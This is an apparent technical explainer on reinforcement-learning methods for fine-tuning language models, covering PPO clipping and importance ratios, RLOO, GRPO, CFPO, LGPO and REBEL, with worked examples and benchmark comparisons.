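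A limit on ratios is also much stricter for rare tokens. A token with a probability of 1% reaches the upper limit at 1.2%, while a token at 90% can rise to 100% without reaching it. Lambert notes that the clip can therefore stop a model from learning tokens that are important but initially improbable, such as a key step in an argument.

In 2017 the evidence for the clip came from small networks learning to control simulated robots. Schulman and colleagues trained on seven such tasks with three random seeds each, and scaled the results so that a random policy scored 0 and the best run scored 1. The average score was 0.82 with the clip at ε = 0.2, between 0.62 and 0.74 with penalties on the KL divergence from the behaviour policy, and −0.39 with neither. The last average is negative because of one task, HalfCheetah, in which a two-legged robot learns to run. Without a clip or penalty, its policy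 ended up far worse than random. These networks started from random parameters, whereas RLHF starts from a model that already writes well.

### Correcting for older samples and limiting the step

Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, write the four cases as a single expression:

gradient = (1 or 0) · Aₜ · ρₜ · ∇log π(yₜ|x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

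The probability ratio between the current policy and the one that generated the samples appears twice in the gradient of PPO's clipped objective. It multiplies each sample's gradient, which corrects for the sample having come from an older policy. It also determines whether that gradient is kept or set to zero, which limits the update. One can remove either use and keep the other.

The multiplier is a form of importance sampling, a standard way to estimate an average under one distribution from samples of another. It corrects the bias in the earlier example with two possible responses, where the current policy gives A and B equally often but the data come from an older model that gave A 90% of the time. Each sample of A gets the weight 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, and each sample of B gets 0.5/0.1, or 5. The average gradient of the log-probability is then 0.9 × 0.56 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 5 × 0.5, which is zero,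 the correct value. However, the weighted estimate is noisy, because ten samples from the older model have a 35% chance of containing no B, and any B that does appear counts nine times as much as an A.

At the first gradient step on a new batch, the current policy and the behaviour policy are the same model, so every ratio is exactly 1. Multiplying by the ratio changes nothing and no token is outside the clipping range, so PPO's gradient is the ordinary policy gradient. The two differ only from the second step on. According to Lambert, one to four steps per batch is common. With one step per batch, the clip has no effect, even if the code includes it.

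### Token, prefix and whole-response ratios

PPO for language models clips each token separately, so it does not limit how much the probability of a whole response can change. Suppose a response has 200 tokens and each has become 10% more likely. Every ratio is 1.1, well inside a clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2, so the clip has no effect. But the ratios multiply, and 1.1²⁰⁰ is about 190 million, so the response is now about 190 million times as likely as when the model generated it. In practice the ratios rarely all move the same way, though a positive score for the whole response does push up the probability of every token in it.

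The token ratio is also the wrong correction for older samples. The current policy reaches token t only after producing the tokens before it, so the weight should include how likely it now is to produce them. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (Lei, Cheng and Tao, 2026) proves that the exact weight for the gradient at token t is the prefix ratio, the product of all the token ratios up to and including t. The weight omits later tokens because their ratios average to 1 under the behaviour policy.

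This result assumes that each token has its own advantage, computed for the current policy. Most critic-free training instead gives every token the same score, taken from the finished response. That score also depends on the later tokens, which the older model generated, so the exact weight is then the ratio for the whole response. The table lists the options, with their values at token 100 of the 200-token example.

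| Ratio | Formula | Exact with an advantage per token | Exact with one score per response | Value at token 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | ρₜ | no | no | 1.1 |
| Prefix | ρ₁ρ₂…ρₜ | yes | no | about 14,000 |
| Whole response | ρ₁ρ₂…ρ_T | yes | yes | about 190 million |
| Length-normalised | (ρ₁ρ₂…ρ_T)^(1/T) | no | no | 1.1 |

The exact ratios are too noisy to use directly on long responses. In *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization*, Cai, Wu and colleagues (2026) estimate the noise by assuming, for simplicity, that the logarithms of the token ratios are independent and normally distributed with variance σ². The product of t ratios then has variance e^(tσ²) − 1. If a typical token ratio is within about 10% of 1 (σ = 0.1), the variance is about 6 at 200 tokens and 22,000 at 1,000. At 1,000 tokens, a handful of responses would dominate every update.

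Length normalisation avoids this explosion by taking the geometric mean of the token ratios. Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), a 2025 method, clips this mean. It needs a far narrower clip range, because averaging over many tokens keeps the mean very close to 1. Cai and colleagues put the usual range at around 10⁻¹ for token ratios and 10⁻⁴ for GSPO. GSPO therefore limits how much a response's probability changes, but the limit loosens quickly as responses get longer. With a range of 0.0004, the clip starts to act when a 200-token response has become about 8% more likely, or when a 10,000-token response has become about 55 times as likely.

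Two recent methods keep the prefix ratio and adapt the clip range to it. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses the full product and widens the range in proportion to √t, because the spread of the product's logarithm grows at that rate. Cai and colleagues use the geometric mean of the prefix and narrow the range roughly as 1/√t, because a mean varies less as it covers more tokens. Both teams report better results than GRPO and GSPO in mathematical reasoning.

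### RLOO and GRPO: baselines from a group of responses

PPO normally gets its advantages from a critic network about as large as the policy. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) needs neither the critic nor the clip. The trainer samples k responses to the same prompt and uses the average reward of the other k − 1 as the baseline for each:

Aᵢ = Rᵢ − (sum of the other rewards) / (k − 1)

R is the reward after subtracting the KL penalty. The update is otherwise that of REINFORCE, averaged over the k responses.

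Suppose a model gives four answers to a prompt, the reward model predicts ratings of 1, 3, 4 and 4 stars, and the policy has not yet moved from the reference, so the KL penalty is zero. Each answer's baseline is the average rating of the other three, and its advantage is its own rating minus that baseline. The one-star answer has a baseline of (3 + 4 + 4)/3 = 3.67 and an advantage of −2.67. The three-star answer has a baseline of 3 and an advantage of zero. The two four-star answers each have a baseline of 2.67 and an advantage of +1.33. The update lowers the probability of the one-star answer, raises the probability of the two four-star answers, and gives the three-star answer no push. If all four answers had the same rating, the prompt would contribute nothing to the update.

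Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024 and which became the standard method for training on checkable problems, also samples a group of responses. It divides the advantages by the spread of the group's rewards:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

It then applies PPO's clip to each token, with the same advantage throughout a response, and averages over tokens and responses:

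L = −(1/G) Σᵢ (1/Tᵢ) Σₜ min(ρᵢₜAᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) + β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

G is the number of responses in the group, and Tᵢ is the length of response i. The KL penalty is a separate term here, whereas RLOO includes it in the reward.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation matters a great deal for graded feedback, because it keeps the relative sizes of the gaps between ratings within a prompt but discards how large those gaps are compared with other prompts. The ratings 1, 3, 4 and 4 give GRPO advantages of −1.63, 0, +0.82 and +0.82. If the predicted ratings on another prompt are 3.0, 3.2, 3.3 and 3.3, every gap is a tenth as large. RLOO's advantages also shrink to a tenth, but GRPO's stay the same, so GRPO gives as much weight to a difference that labellers might barely notice as to the difference between a one-star and a four-star answer.

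The Dr. GRPO variant leaves out the division by the standard deviation. Its advantages for the first prompt are −2, 0, +1 and +1. Lambert shows that multiplying them by G/(G − 1), here 4/3, gives RLOO's advantages. The two estimates therefore differ only by a constant factor, which a change in the learning rate can offset.

### Experiments that remove the clip

In 2024, Ahmadian and colleagues tested the components of PPO in an RLHF setting, using models of about 7 billion parameters and reward models trained on binary human comparisons. On average, the clip affected less than 5% of the loss in each batch. They turned off the clip, then also removed the ratio. Neither change harmed learning, and if anything the reward rose slightly. They attribute this to starting from a fine-tuned language model, which already concentrates its probability on a few sensible tokens at each step. The policy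 therefore changes slowly, and the destructive updates seen in robotics are rare.

They also compared complete algorithms, with GPT-4 as the judge. RLOO with four responses per prompt won 77.9% of comparisons with the reference summaries of Reddit posts, against 67.6% for PPO. On a dialogue dataset with a Llama model, the figures were 64.1% for RLOO and 32.0% for PPO. These gaps are weaker evidence about the clip than the ablation is, because PPO also differs from RLOO in having a critic and in treating each token as an action. In the dialogue runs, PPO's answers averaged only 17 tokens, compared with 61 for RLOO, so the PPO run may simply have gone wrong.

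In 2026, Zhang, Kim and colleagues got a different result when they trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target and a program checks the answer. They used GRPO with two updates per batch and no KL penalty. Setting the multiplier to 1 while keeping the switch barely affected stability, but removing the switch while keeping the multiplier made training unstable. The multiplier was also unnecessary in GSPO and in DAPO, another relative of GRPO.

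Lei and colleagues' results with CISPO support the same conclusion. CISPO caps the ratio that multiplies each token's gradient, but it never removes the gradient, however far the token's probability has moved. Training collapsed on an 8-billion-parameter model, both with fresh samples and with samples two steps old.

Zhang, Kim and colleagues then took a single update per batch. As the formula implies, the ratios stayed at 1, so the clip never took effect. Within 800 steps the reward rose and then collapsed, and the policy drifted far from the reference. A KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 did not prevent the collapse, and the reward fell to zero at around step 900. They tried no other coefficient in this setting. A mathematical reasoning run with a 1.5-billion-parameter model also deteriorated sharply late in training.

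How often a trainer reuses samples explains part of the disagreement with Ahmadian and colleagues. If few tokens reach the clipping limit, removing it can make little difference. Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues (2026), in *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*, distinguish two ways a batch becomes outdated. A trainer can split it into parts and update on each in turn, so that the later parts come from a slightly outdated model, or can go through the same responses several times. Splitting a batch into as many as eight parts did not make GRPO collapse, but going through it eight times made training unstable, and most configurations had collapsed by sixteen. Combining four passes with splitting could also cause a collapse. All these runs used clipping, so clipping does not make unlimited reuse safe.

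But reuse cannot be the whole explanation, because the runs with one update per batch reused nothing and still collapsed. Those runs may still have been slightly off-policy, because the generation and training software did not match exactly. Advantage scaling probably matters too. Suppose one of eight answers to a Countdown problem is correct and earns a reward of 1, while the others earn 0. Dr. GRPO gives the correct answer an advantage of 0.875, and GRPO gives it 2.65, three times as much. When Zhang, Kim and colleagues repeated their ablation with Dr. GRPO, the final reward was 0.74 with the clip and 0.73 without it. They suggest that larger updates need a stronger limit. But the Dr. GRPO runs lasted only 300 steps, and the team did not test Dr. GRPO with one update per batch, the setting in which GRPO collapsed later.

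The KL penalty is another possible explanation. Ahmadian and colleagues trained with one and varied its coefficient, β, from 0.1 to 1 in sensitivity tests. Zhang, Kim and colleagues mostly trained without it. They also tested an objective with neither ratio nor clip, modelled on a published method called GPG, and it collapsed within 180 steps in both runs. A sufficiently strong KL penalty stabilised it, so the penalty may also have kept training stable without the clip in the 2024 experiments. However, the coefficients are not directly comparable, because their effect depends on the scale of the rewards.

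The tasks differ as well. Most of the 2026 ablations use rewards that a program can check, usually 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, and none of those described here uses human ratings directly. With such rewards, many groups of answers are tied and contribute no gradient. A reward model almost never gives exact ties, so nearly every response contributes to the gradient, and under GRPO even a group of equally good answers produces a full-sized update. The policy can also raise a learned reward by exploiting the reward model's mistakes, which it cannot do when a program checks an arithmetic answer. The Countdown results show that unclipped training can collapse, but because of these differences they give little guidance on how often it would collapse with human feedback.

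### Clipping-Free Policy Optimization

If some limit on the step is needed, it need not be a sudden one. Çağatan and colleagues replace the clip with a quadratic penalty on the ratio, which they take from a method for simulated environments called Simple Policy Optimization. For each token, Clipping-Free Policy Optimization (CFPO) maximises

ρₜA − (|A| / 2ε)(ρₜ − 1)²

The derivative with respect to the ratio is A − |A|(ρₜ − 1)/ε. It is zero at ρₜ = 1 + ε when the advantage is positive and at ρₜ = 1 − ε when it is negative, so the best ratio for a token considered alone is at the edge of PPO's clipping range. The table shows the slope of each objective for an advantage of 1 and ε = 0.2. A positive slope raises the token's probability, and a negative slope lowers it.

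| Objective | Ratio 0.8 | Ratio 1.0 | Ratio 1.1 | Ratio 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| PPO clip | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| CFPO | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

CFPO's gradient shrinks as a token's ratio approaches the edge of the range and reverses if the ratio goes past it. The three objectives have the same slope at a ratio of 1, so with one update per batch CFPO is also an ordinary policy gradient and would not have prevented the collapse on Countdown. CFPO also doesn't limit how much the probability of a whole response can change. If all 200 tokens of a response reached their optimal ratio of 1.2, the response would be about 7 quadrillion times as likely as before.

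With PPO's clip, the best ratio does not depend on the size of the advantage. A slightly better answer and a much better one have the same target ratio, 1 + ε, and the larger advantage has more influence only when the two compete for the same parameters. With a fixed penalty on the squared log-ratio, which some methods for older responses use, a larger advantage justifies a larger change in the ratio.

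For the RLHF test, Çağatan and colleagues started from a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B and a public reward model. They sampled two responses per prompt, computed advantages with RLOO, and compared CFPO with PPO's usual clipped loss. The "clipped" columns below combine RLOO's baseline with PPO's loss, whereas Ahmadian and colleagues used RLOO without clipping. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard use GPT-4.1 to compare answers with those of a reference model. The length-controlled version of AlpacaEval corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers. IFEval checks whether answers follow precise instructions, and the capability score averages six general tests.

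| Measure | Before RLHF | Clipped | Clipped, no KL | CFPO | CFPO, no KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, win rate (%) | 3.5 | 18.2 | 16.4 | 17.1 | 16.1 |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled (%) | 5.2 | 7.3 | 8.2 | 11.3 | 11.6 |
| Arena-Hard (%) | 6.5 | 21.8 | 22.1 | 20.1 | 22.5 |
| IFEval (%) | 59.6 | 47.0 | 44.1 | 55.6 | 54.2 |
| Capability score | 0.603 | 0.531 | 0.505 | 0.577 | 0.572 |
| Capability loss | – | 12% | 16% | 4% | 5% |

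The uncorrected win rates are close, but the clipped model's answers grew longer as its reward rose, and much of its gain came from that length. When win rates are corrected for length, CFPO leads by 4.0 points with the KL penalty and 3.4 without it. Length seems to have helped CFPO too, since its win rate falls from 17.1% to 11.3% after the correction. The clipped model lost most on tests of common sense and science questions. Both models with a KL penalty improved on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and the clipped one improved slightly more.

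CFPO may have kept more of the model's original abilities only because it changed the model more slowly. Çağatan and colleagues used the software's default settings for both methods, so a clipped run with a lower learning rate might have made a similar trade-off. CFPO's dominance on length-controlled wins makes this less likely to be the full explanation, but comparing the methods at equal distance from the starting model would be a better test.

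On mathematical reasoning, CFPO learned more slowly than GRPO at first but reached about the same accuracy. It tolerated more reuse of samples, though at sixteen passes it too broke down for the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter base models. Those two models also did worse on GSM8K with CFPO than with GRPO, more often leaving answers unfinished or switching to another language.

### Likelihood-Gated Policy Optimization

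Zhang, Kim and colleagues wanted a limit that still works with one update per batch, which rules out any method based on the ratio. Their Likelihood-Gated Policy Optimization (LGPO) looks only at how likely the current policy finds a response. It computes the average log-probability per token,

ℓ = (1/T) Σₜ log π(yₜ|x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

and drops the response from the update if ℓ is above a threshold τ. The remaining responses get the plain policy gradient, with GRPO's advantages and no ratio. The team set τ = −0.15, which drops a response when the geometric mean of its token probabilities exceeds about 0.86. They recommend choosing a threshold that catches the most likely 10–20% of responses.

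They motivate the rule with a theorem. If an update changes the probability p of one outcome by a small amount δ, the KL divergence between the old and new distributions is at least about δ²/(2p(1 − p)). For a given δ, this bound is largest when p is close to 0 or 1. If a token's probability changes by 0.001, the bound is about 25 times as large at p = 0.99 as at p = 0.5. They gate only the high-probability end because a response with a low average consists mostly of tokens of moderate probability.

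The theorem assumes a fixed change δ in a token's probability, but in a gradient step δ depends on the token's current probability p. If an update changes the token's logit, the raw score from which the model computes its probability, by a fixed amount Δ, then δ is about p(1 − p)Δ and the divergence is about p(1 − p)Δ²/2. The divergence is then smallest when p is near 0 or 1, which reverses the theorem's conclusion. Zhang, Kim and colleagues acknowledge that raw gradients on near-certain tokens are small, but reply that Adam, the usual optimiser, rescales gradients so that these tokens' probabilities can still change. That is plausible, but the case for LGPO rests more on its experiments than on the theorem.

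Those experiments are fairly strong within their range. With one update per batch, LGPO stayed stable on Countdown for 800 steps, while GRPO collapsed within that time. Dropping the same share of responses at random led to collapse within 100 steps, so the gain does not come from smaller batches. Dropping likely responses only when their advantage was positive also failed. This last result is surprising at first, because a negative advantage makes a near-certain response less certain. The authors suggest that a failed answer contains many correct steps about which the model is rightly confident, and that penalising all its tokens makes the model less likely to produce those steps. This credit-assignment problem arises because the whole response gets a single score.

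With several updates per batch, LGPO roughly matched GRPO. After training on mathematics, the 3-billion-parameter model averaged 26.0% on four benchmarks with LGPO and 25.5% with GRPO, while a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 34.0% with LGPO and 33.0% with GRPO. An epoch took 2.85 hours with LGPO and 3.37 with GRPO, because LGPO does not need to recompute probabilities under the old policy. On Countdown with sixteen updates per batch, LGPO's final reward was 0.76 and GRPO's was 0.66. A looser threshold let training collapse early, while a tighter one removed too much of the signal and also made training unstable in the end.

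LGPO has not been tested on human feedback, where two features of its rule could cause trouble. On Countdown it dropped about a quarter of all training tokens, but nearly half of these came from tied groups and would have contributed nothing anyway. A reward model's continuous scores would produce few ties, so the same threshold would discard more information. The rule also excludes the model's most confident answers from training. If a chat model gives a stock answer with an average token probability above 0.86, LGPO will drop that answer from every update, and even consistent one-star ratings from labellers will never directly reduce its probability.

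## Regressing reward differences between two responses

In PPO, CFPO and LGPO, the point at which training stops changing a response's probability depends on that probability and not on the size of the reward. The KL-regularised objective can set this point using the reward, because its exact solution specifies how much each response's probability should change for a given reward. A trainer can fit the policy to that solution by regression.

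### The best policy for the KL-regularised objective

For a single prompt x, the objective is a sum over all possible responses:

Σ π(y|x) [r(x,y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))]

Because r equals β log e^(r/β), the reward can go inside the logarithm:

−β Σ π(y|x) log(π(y|x) / [π_ref(y|x) e^(r(x,y)/β)])

The expression in square brackets is a positive weight for each response. These weights do not add up to one, but dividing each by their total, Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y|x) e^(r(x,y)/β), turns them into a probability distribution:

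π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Written in terms of π*, the objective becomes

β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*)

Only the second term depends on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so π* is the policy that maximizes the objective, and the maximum is β log Z(x).

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses and β = 1:

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Weight | Optimal probability | Log-ratio |
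|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 1.36 | 0.09 | −1.67 |
| B | 0.3 | 2 | 2.22 | 0.15 | −0.67 |
| C | 0.2 | 4 | 10.92 | 0.75 | 1.33 |

The weights add up to Z = 14.5. The average reward rises from 1.9 under the reference policy to 3.41 under the optimal policy, which has a divergence of 0.74 from the reference. The optimal policy's average reward minus its divergence is 2.67, which is ln 14.5. A policy that always answered C would have an average reward of 4 but a divergence of ln 5, or 1.61, which leaves only 2.39.

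Response B loses half its probability even though its reward is above the reference policy's average. Under the optimal policy, a response gains probability only if its reward exceeds β log Z(x), here 2.67. REINFORCE with the average reward as its baseline would at first push B up slightly, and reverse that push only as the average rose.

### Cancelling the normalising constant

Taking logarithms of the formula for π* and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

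r(x,y) = β log[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

For response C, this is 1.33 + 2.67 = 4. One simple way to train is to adjust the policy until the right-hand side of the identity matches the reward of every sampled response. The log-ratio is easy to compute, but Z(x) is a sum over every response the model could give, and there are far too many to list.

Z(x) is hard to estimate by sampling. It is the average of e^(r/β) over the reference policy's responses, and when β is small, a few rare responses dominate that average. With β = 0.1, a response with a reward of 4 counts about ten trillion times as much as one with a reward of 1, so a sample that misses the best responses can give an estimate that is much too low. Some methods estimate Z(x) anyway so that they can train on one response at a time.

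Z(x) depends on the prompt but not on the response. Subtracting the identity for a second response y′ to the same prompt removes it:

r(x,y) − r(x,y′) = β log[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] − β log[π*(y′|x)/π_ref(y′|x)]

In the example, the rewards of C and A differ by 3, and their log-ratios differ by 1.33 − (−1.67), which is also 3. Direct Preference Optimization relies on the same cancellation, but fits the difference in log-ratios to binary comparisons instead of rewards.

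*Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls this equation the pairwise consistency condition. If a policy satisfies it for every pair of responses, each response's log-ratio must equal r/β plus a constant shared by all responses. The probabilities must sum to one, which fixes the constant, so the policy must be π*.

Satisfying the condition for some pairs is not enough. A policy that gives A 1.1% of the time, B 90% and C 8.9% satisfies it for A and C, but its average reward is only about 2.2.

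### How REBEL works

Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, turned the condition into a training algorithm. Each round has four steps:

1. Sample two responses, y and y′, to each prompt from the current policy π_t.
2. Score both responses with the reward model.
3. Train the policy to minimise the squared error (βh − d)², where d = r(x,y) − r(x,y′) is the difference in rewards and h is the difference in log-ratios, log[π(y|x)/π_t(y|x)] − log[π(y′|x)/π_t(y′|x)].
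4. Make the trained policy the new π_t and start again.

REBEL needs no critic, probability-ratio weights or clipping. One of the two responses can also come from another source, such as a fixed dataset of good answers.

The log-ratios compare the policy with the policy at the start of the round, so β limits how far it moves in each round but not how far it drifts from the original model. To control this drift in their summarisation experiments, Gao and colleagues used a separate reward penalty of 0.05 times the log-ratio between π_t and the supervised model.

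Regression uses the size of the reward difference, so its results depend on how well the rewards are scaled. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025), which builds on REBEL, treats the learned reward as a noisy estimate of the unknown reward behind the annotators' judgements. Random errors in the rewards average out over many pairs, but a consistent error, such as a bonus for long answers, remains, and the policy learns it along with the rest of the reward.

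A group of people can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no reward can represent such preferences. For these cases, Gao and colleagues replace each response's reward with its margin over a third response y″, which is twice the probability that the response beats y″, minus one. If y has an 80% chance of beating y″ and y′ has a 60% chance, the margins are 0.6 and 0.2, and the regression target is their difference, 0.4. They analysed this version mathematically but did not test it.

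### Why an overshoot reverses the gradient

Differentiating the squared error gives 2β(βh − d) times ∇log π(y|x) − ∇log π(y′|x). Gradient descent moves the parameters in the opposite direction:

2β(d − βh) [∇log π(y|x) − ∇log π(y′|x)]

The factor d − βh is the part of the reward difference that the policy has not yet matched. At the start of a round h is zero, so the push is proportional to the whole reward difference. It shrinks as the better response gains on the worse one, vanishes at h = d/β, and changes sign beyond that. The table shows d − βh for β = 1:

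| Difference in rewards | h = 0 | h = 1 | h = 3 | h = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 | −3 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | −1 |

In REBEL, a reward difference of 1 multiplies the better response's likelihood relative to the other by e, or about 2.7, and a difference of 3 multiplies it by about 20. The grade therefore sets how far the policy should move as well as how strongly training pushes it.

REBEL also restrains changes in the probability of a whole response, which token-level clipping does not. In the earlier example of 200 tokens that each become 10% more likely, h is 200 × ln 1.1, or about 19, if the other response's probability stays the same. With a reward difference of 3, the factor is then about −16, and the gradient strongly pushes the response's probability back down.

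The restraint applies only to the difference between the two log-ratios, so if both responses become a thousand times less likely, h and the loss do not change. The lost probability goes to responses outside the pair, whatever their quality. Sampling new pairs helps, because a bad response that has become common will soon appear in a pair and lose probability to a better one.

The other gap is that the restraint lasts only one round. The next round resets h to zero and starts from any remaining overshoot. If a trainer takes only one gradient step per round, h is zero whenever the gradient is computed, so the restraint never pulls the policy back.

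Yao and colleagues worked out what that single step is. They took a group of K responses, applied the squared loss to every pair and differentiated it at the current policy. The result is a multiple of

(1/K) Σ (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) ∇log π(yᵢ|x)

which is REINFORCE with the group's average as the baseline. For the ratings 1, 3, 4 and 4, the first response's differences from the others add up to −2 − 3 − 3 = −8, or four times its advantage of −2. The derivation does not assume that the current policy generated the responses. However, Yao and colleagues warn that this does not guarantee a good result from arbitrary data, because one step on a few samples may point away from the best policy.

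Like PPO, REBEL therefore differs from an unclipped policy gradient only after the first step on a batch. With one step per batch and no other penalty, REBEL would probably not have prevented the collapse that Zhang, Kim and colleagues saw on Countdown.

### Mirror descent and the natural policy gradient

If the regression in step 3 reaches zero error for every possible pair, the new policy is

π_(t+1)(y|x) ∝ π_t(y|x) e^(r(x,y)/β)

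where ∝ means "proportional to". This is mirror descent, a standard optimisation method that at each step maximises the objective minus a measure of distance from the current point, here the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues list three known properties of these exact updates. The average reward never falls from one round to the next, the distance between successive policies stays bounded if the rewards are bounded, and the gap to the best policy shrinks in proportion to 1/T after T rounds.

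In the three-response example, the probability of C rises from 20% to 75% after one exact round, 97% after two and 99.6% after three. T rounds with penalty β have the same effect as one round with penalty β/T, so without a further penalty the policy ends up always giving the highest-scoring response.

The extra penalty in the reward prevents this. Let γ be its coefficient, which was 0.05 for summarisation, and let π₀ be the supervised model. Exact updates stop changing the policy π when r − γ log(π/π₀) is the same for every response, which means π is proportional to π₀ e^(r/γ). This policy is the solution of the original KL-regularised objective with penalty γ, and β affects only how quickly training approaches it.

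A trainer could skip the rounds and regress directly towards that solution, with the supervised model as a fixed reference. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang et al., 2026) argues for resetting the reference instead. With a fixed reference, the policy can improve much only if the penalty is weak, but a weak penalty lets the policy drift into regions where it rarely produces good responses and learns very slowly. With resets, a strong penalty can keep each round short and stable while the improvements add up over many rounds.

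Mirror descent assumes a perfect fit. The natural policy gradient corresponds to a rougher fit, a single step of the Gauss–Newton method. That method replaces a model's predictions by straight-line approximations and then solves the resulting least-squares problem exactly. Let g(y) be ∇log π_t(y|x), and let δ be the change in the parameters. The log-ratio of y is then approximately g(y)·δ, and the loss is approximately

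E[(β(g(y) − g(y′))·δ − (r(x,y) − r(x,y′)))²]

Setting its derivative to zero gives

β E[(g(y) − g(y′))(g(y) − g(y′))ᵀ] δ = E[(g(y) − g(y′))(r(x,y) − r(x,y′))]

When both responses come independently from π_t, all the terms that mix y with y′ vanish, because the average of g is zero. This is the fact that makes a baseline harmless in REINFORCE. The left side becomes 2βFδ, where F = E[g(y)g(y)ᵀ] is the Fisher information matrix, and the right side becomes 2E[g(y)r(x,y)], which is twice the policy gradient. The solution is

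δ = (1/β) F⁻¹ E[g(y)r(x,y)]

This is the natural policy gradient with step size 1/β. The matrix F measures how much each change in the parameters alters the model's output, so multiplying by its inverse controls the size of each step in the policy rather than in the parameters. If F has no inverse, a generalised inverse takes its place.

The ordinary and natural gradients differ for a prompt with two possible answers and one parameter, the log-odds of the better answer. If the policy gives the better answer with probability p, the ordinary gradient is p(1 − p)d. This is 0.25d when p is 50% but 0.0099d when p is 1%, so the log-odds increase about 25 times more slowly when p is 1%. F is also p(1 − p), so the natural gradient step is d/β in both cases.

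No one can compute F for a model with billions of parameters. Gao and colleagues used AdamW, an ordinary gradient-based optimiser, which made four passes over each batch in their summarisation runs. Practical REBEL therefore falls somewhere between policy gradient, which corresponds to taking a single step, and mirror descent, which corresponds to fitting the reward differences perfectly. They report that the squared error stayed fairly low while they trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model. However, two answers from the same policy often have similar rewards, and when they do, even a policy that had not changed would have a small error.

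### Summarisation results

Gao and colleagues tested REBEL on the Reddit summarisation task, starting from supervised Pythia models of three sizes. GPT-4 compared each model's summaries of 600 posts with human-written ones. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each model won and its KL divergence from the supervised model. Like REBEL, iterative DPO samples new pairs each round, but it uses only which response has the higher reward.

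| Method | 1.4B, wins | 1.4B, KL | 2.8B, wins | 2.8B, KL | 6.9B, wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 24.9 | – | 28.2 | – | 45.2 |
| DPO | 42.7 | 29.6 | 53.7 | 64.3 | 68.4 |
| Iterative DPO | 47.2 | 29.7 | 63.1 | 28.1 | – |
| REINFORCE | – | – | – | – | 70.7 (copied) |
| RLOO, 2 responses | – | – | – | – | 74.2 (copied) |
| RLOO, 4 responses | – | – | – | – | 77.9 (copied) |
| PPO | 51.7 | 29.3 | 67.4 | 27.2 | 77.6 (copied) |
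| REBEL | 55.1 | 32.6 | 70.2 | 29.0 | 78.1 |

At the two smaller sizes, REBEL beat PPO by about three points, roughly twice the variation between random seeds. It also diverged further from the supervised model, so part of its lead may come from that extra divergence rather than from a better training method. Gao and colleagues found that the two methods had similar rewards and divergences towards the end of training.

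The 6.9-billion-parameter results do not show which of the leading methods is best. REBEL's win rate varied by 1.7 points between seeds, and it is within half a point of PPO and RLOO with four responses. Gao and colleagues ran neither of those baselines at this size. They copied the REINFORCE and RLOO figures from Ahmadian and colleagues, and the PPO figure from *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, a 2024 study of how to reproduce PPO on this task. Ahmadian and colleagues' PPO run had a win rate of only 67.6%, so two implementations of PPO differed by ten points, far more than the gaps between the leading methods.

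The comparison with iterative DPO is more informative about graded feedback. Both methods sample pairs from the current policy, score them with the same reward model and reset the reference each round, but only REBEL uses the size of the reward difference. REBEL beat iterative DPO by 7.9 points at 1.4 billion parameters and 7.1 at 2.8 billion. Using the size of the difference may not explain the whole gap, because the DPO loss also has no finite target for a pair and the two methods used different values of β. The reward differences also came from a reward model trained on binary comparisons, not from people who had stated how much better one summary was.

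For the 2.8-billion-parameter model, REBEL took less time and memory than the methods that matched its performance. These were PPO, which also uses a critic, and RLOO with four responses, which generates twice as much text. RLOO with two responses and iterative DPO took about as much time and memory as REBEL, while REINFORCE and ordinary DPO took less.

REBEL's main setting is β, and the results depend heavily on it. Gao and colleagues write it as η = 1/β:

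| β | Wins (%) | Reward | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 55.5 | 1.37 | 10.4 |
| 1.4 | 59.9 | 1.60 | 14.2 |
| 1.0 | 70.2 | 2.44 | 29.0 |
| 0.5 | 62.5 | 1.76 | 16.9 |

The last row does not fit the theory. Halving β doubles every target, so exact updates would move the policy at least as far from the supervised model as before, yet the divergence fell from 29.0 to 16.9. Either the optimiser was not solving the regression, or single runs vary a lot.

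### Results with Llama 3

For general chat, Gao and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 Instruct model on prompts from UltraFeedback. In each round, they generated five responses to every prompt in the dataset and trained on the two that a reward model scored highest and lowest. They trained the DPO model on the pairs from REBEL's first round.

| Model | AlpacaEval, length-controlled (%) | AlpacaEval (%) | Arena-Hard (%) | MT-Bench (out of 10) |
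|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 22.9 | 22.6 | 22.3 | 8.10 |
| DPO | 44.9 | 41.6 | 34.0 | 8.11 |
| REBEL, round 1 | 48.3 | 41.8 | 34.5 | 8.13 |
| REBEL, round 2 | 50.0 | 48.5 | 30.4 | 8.07 |
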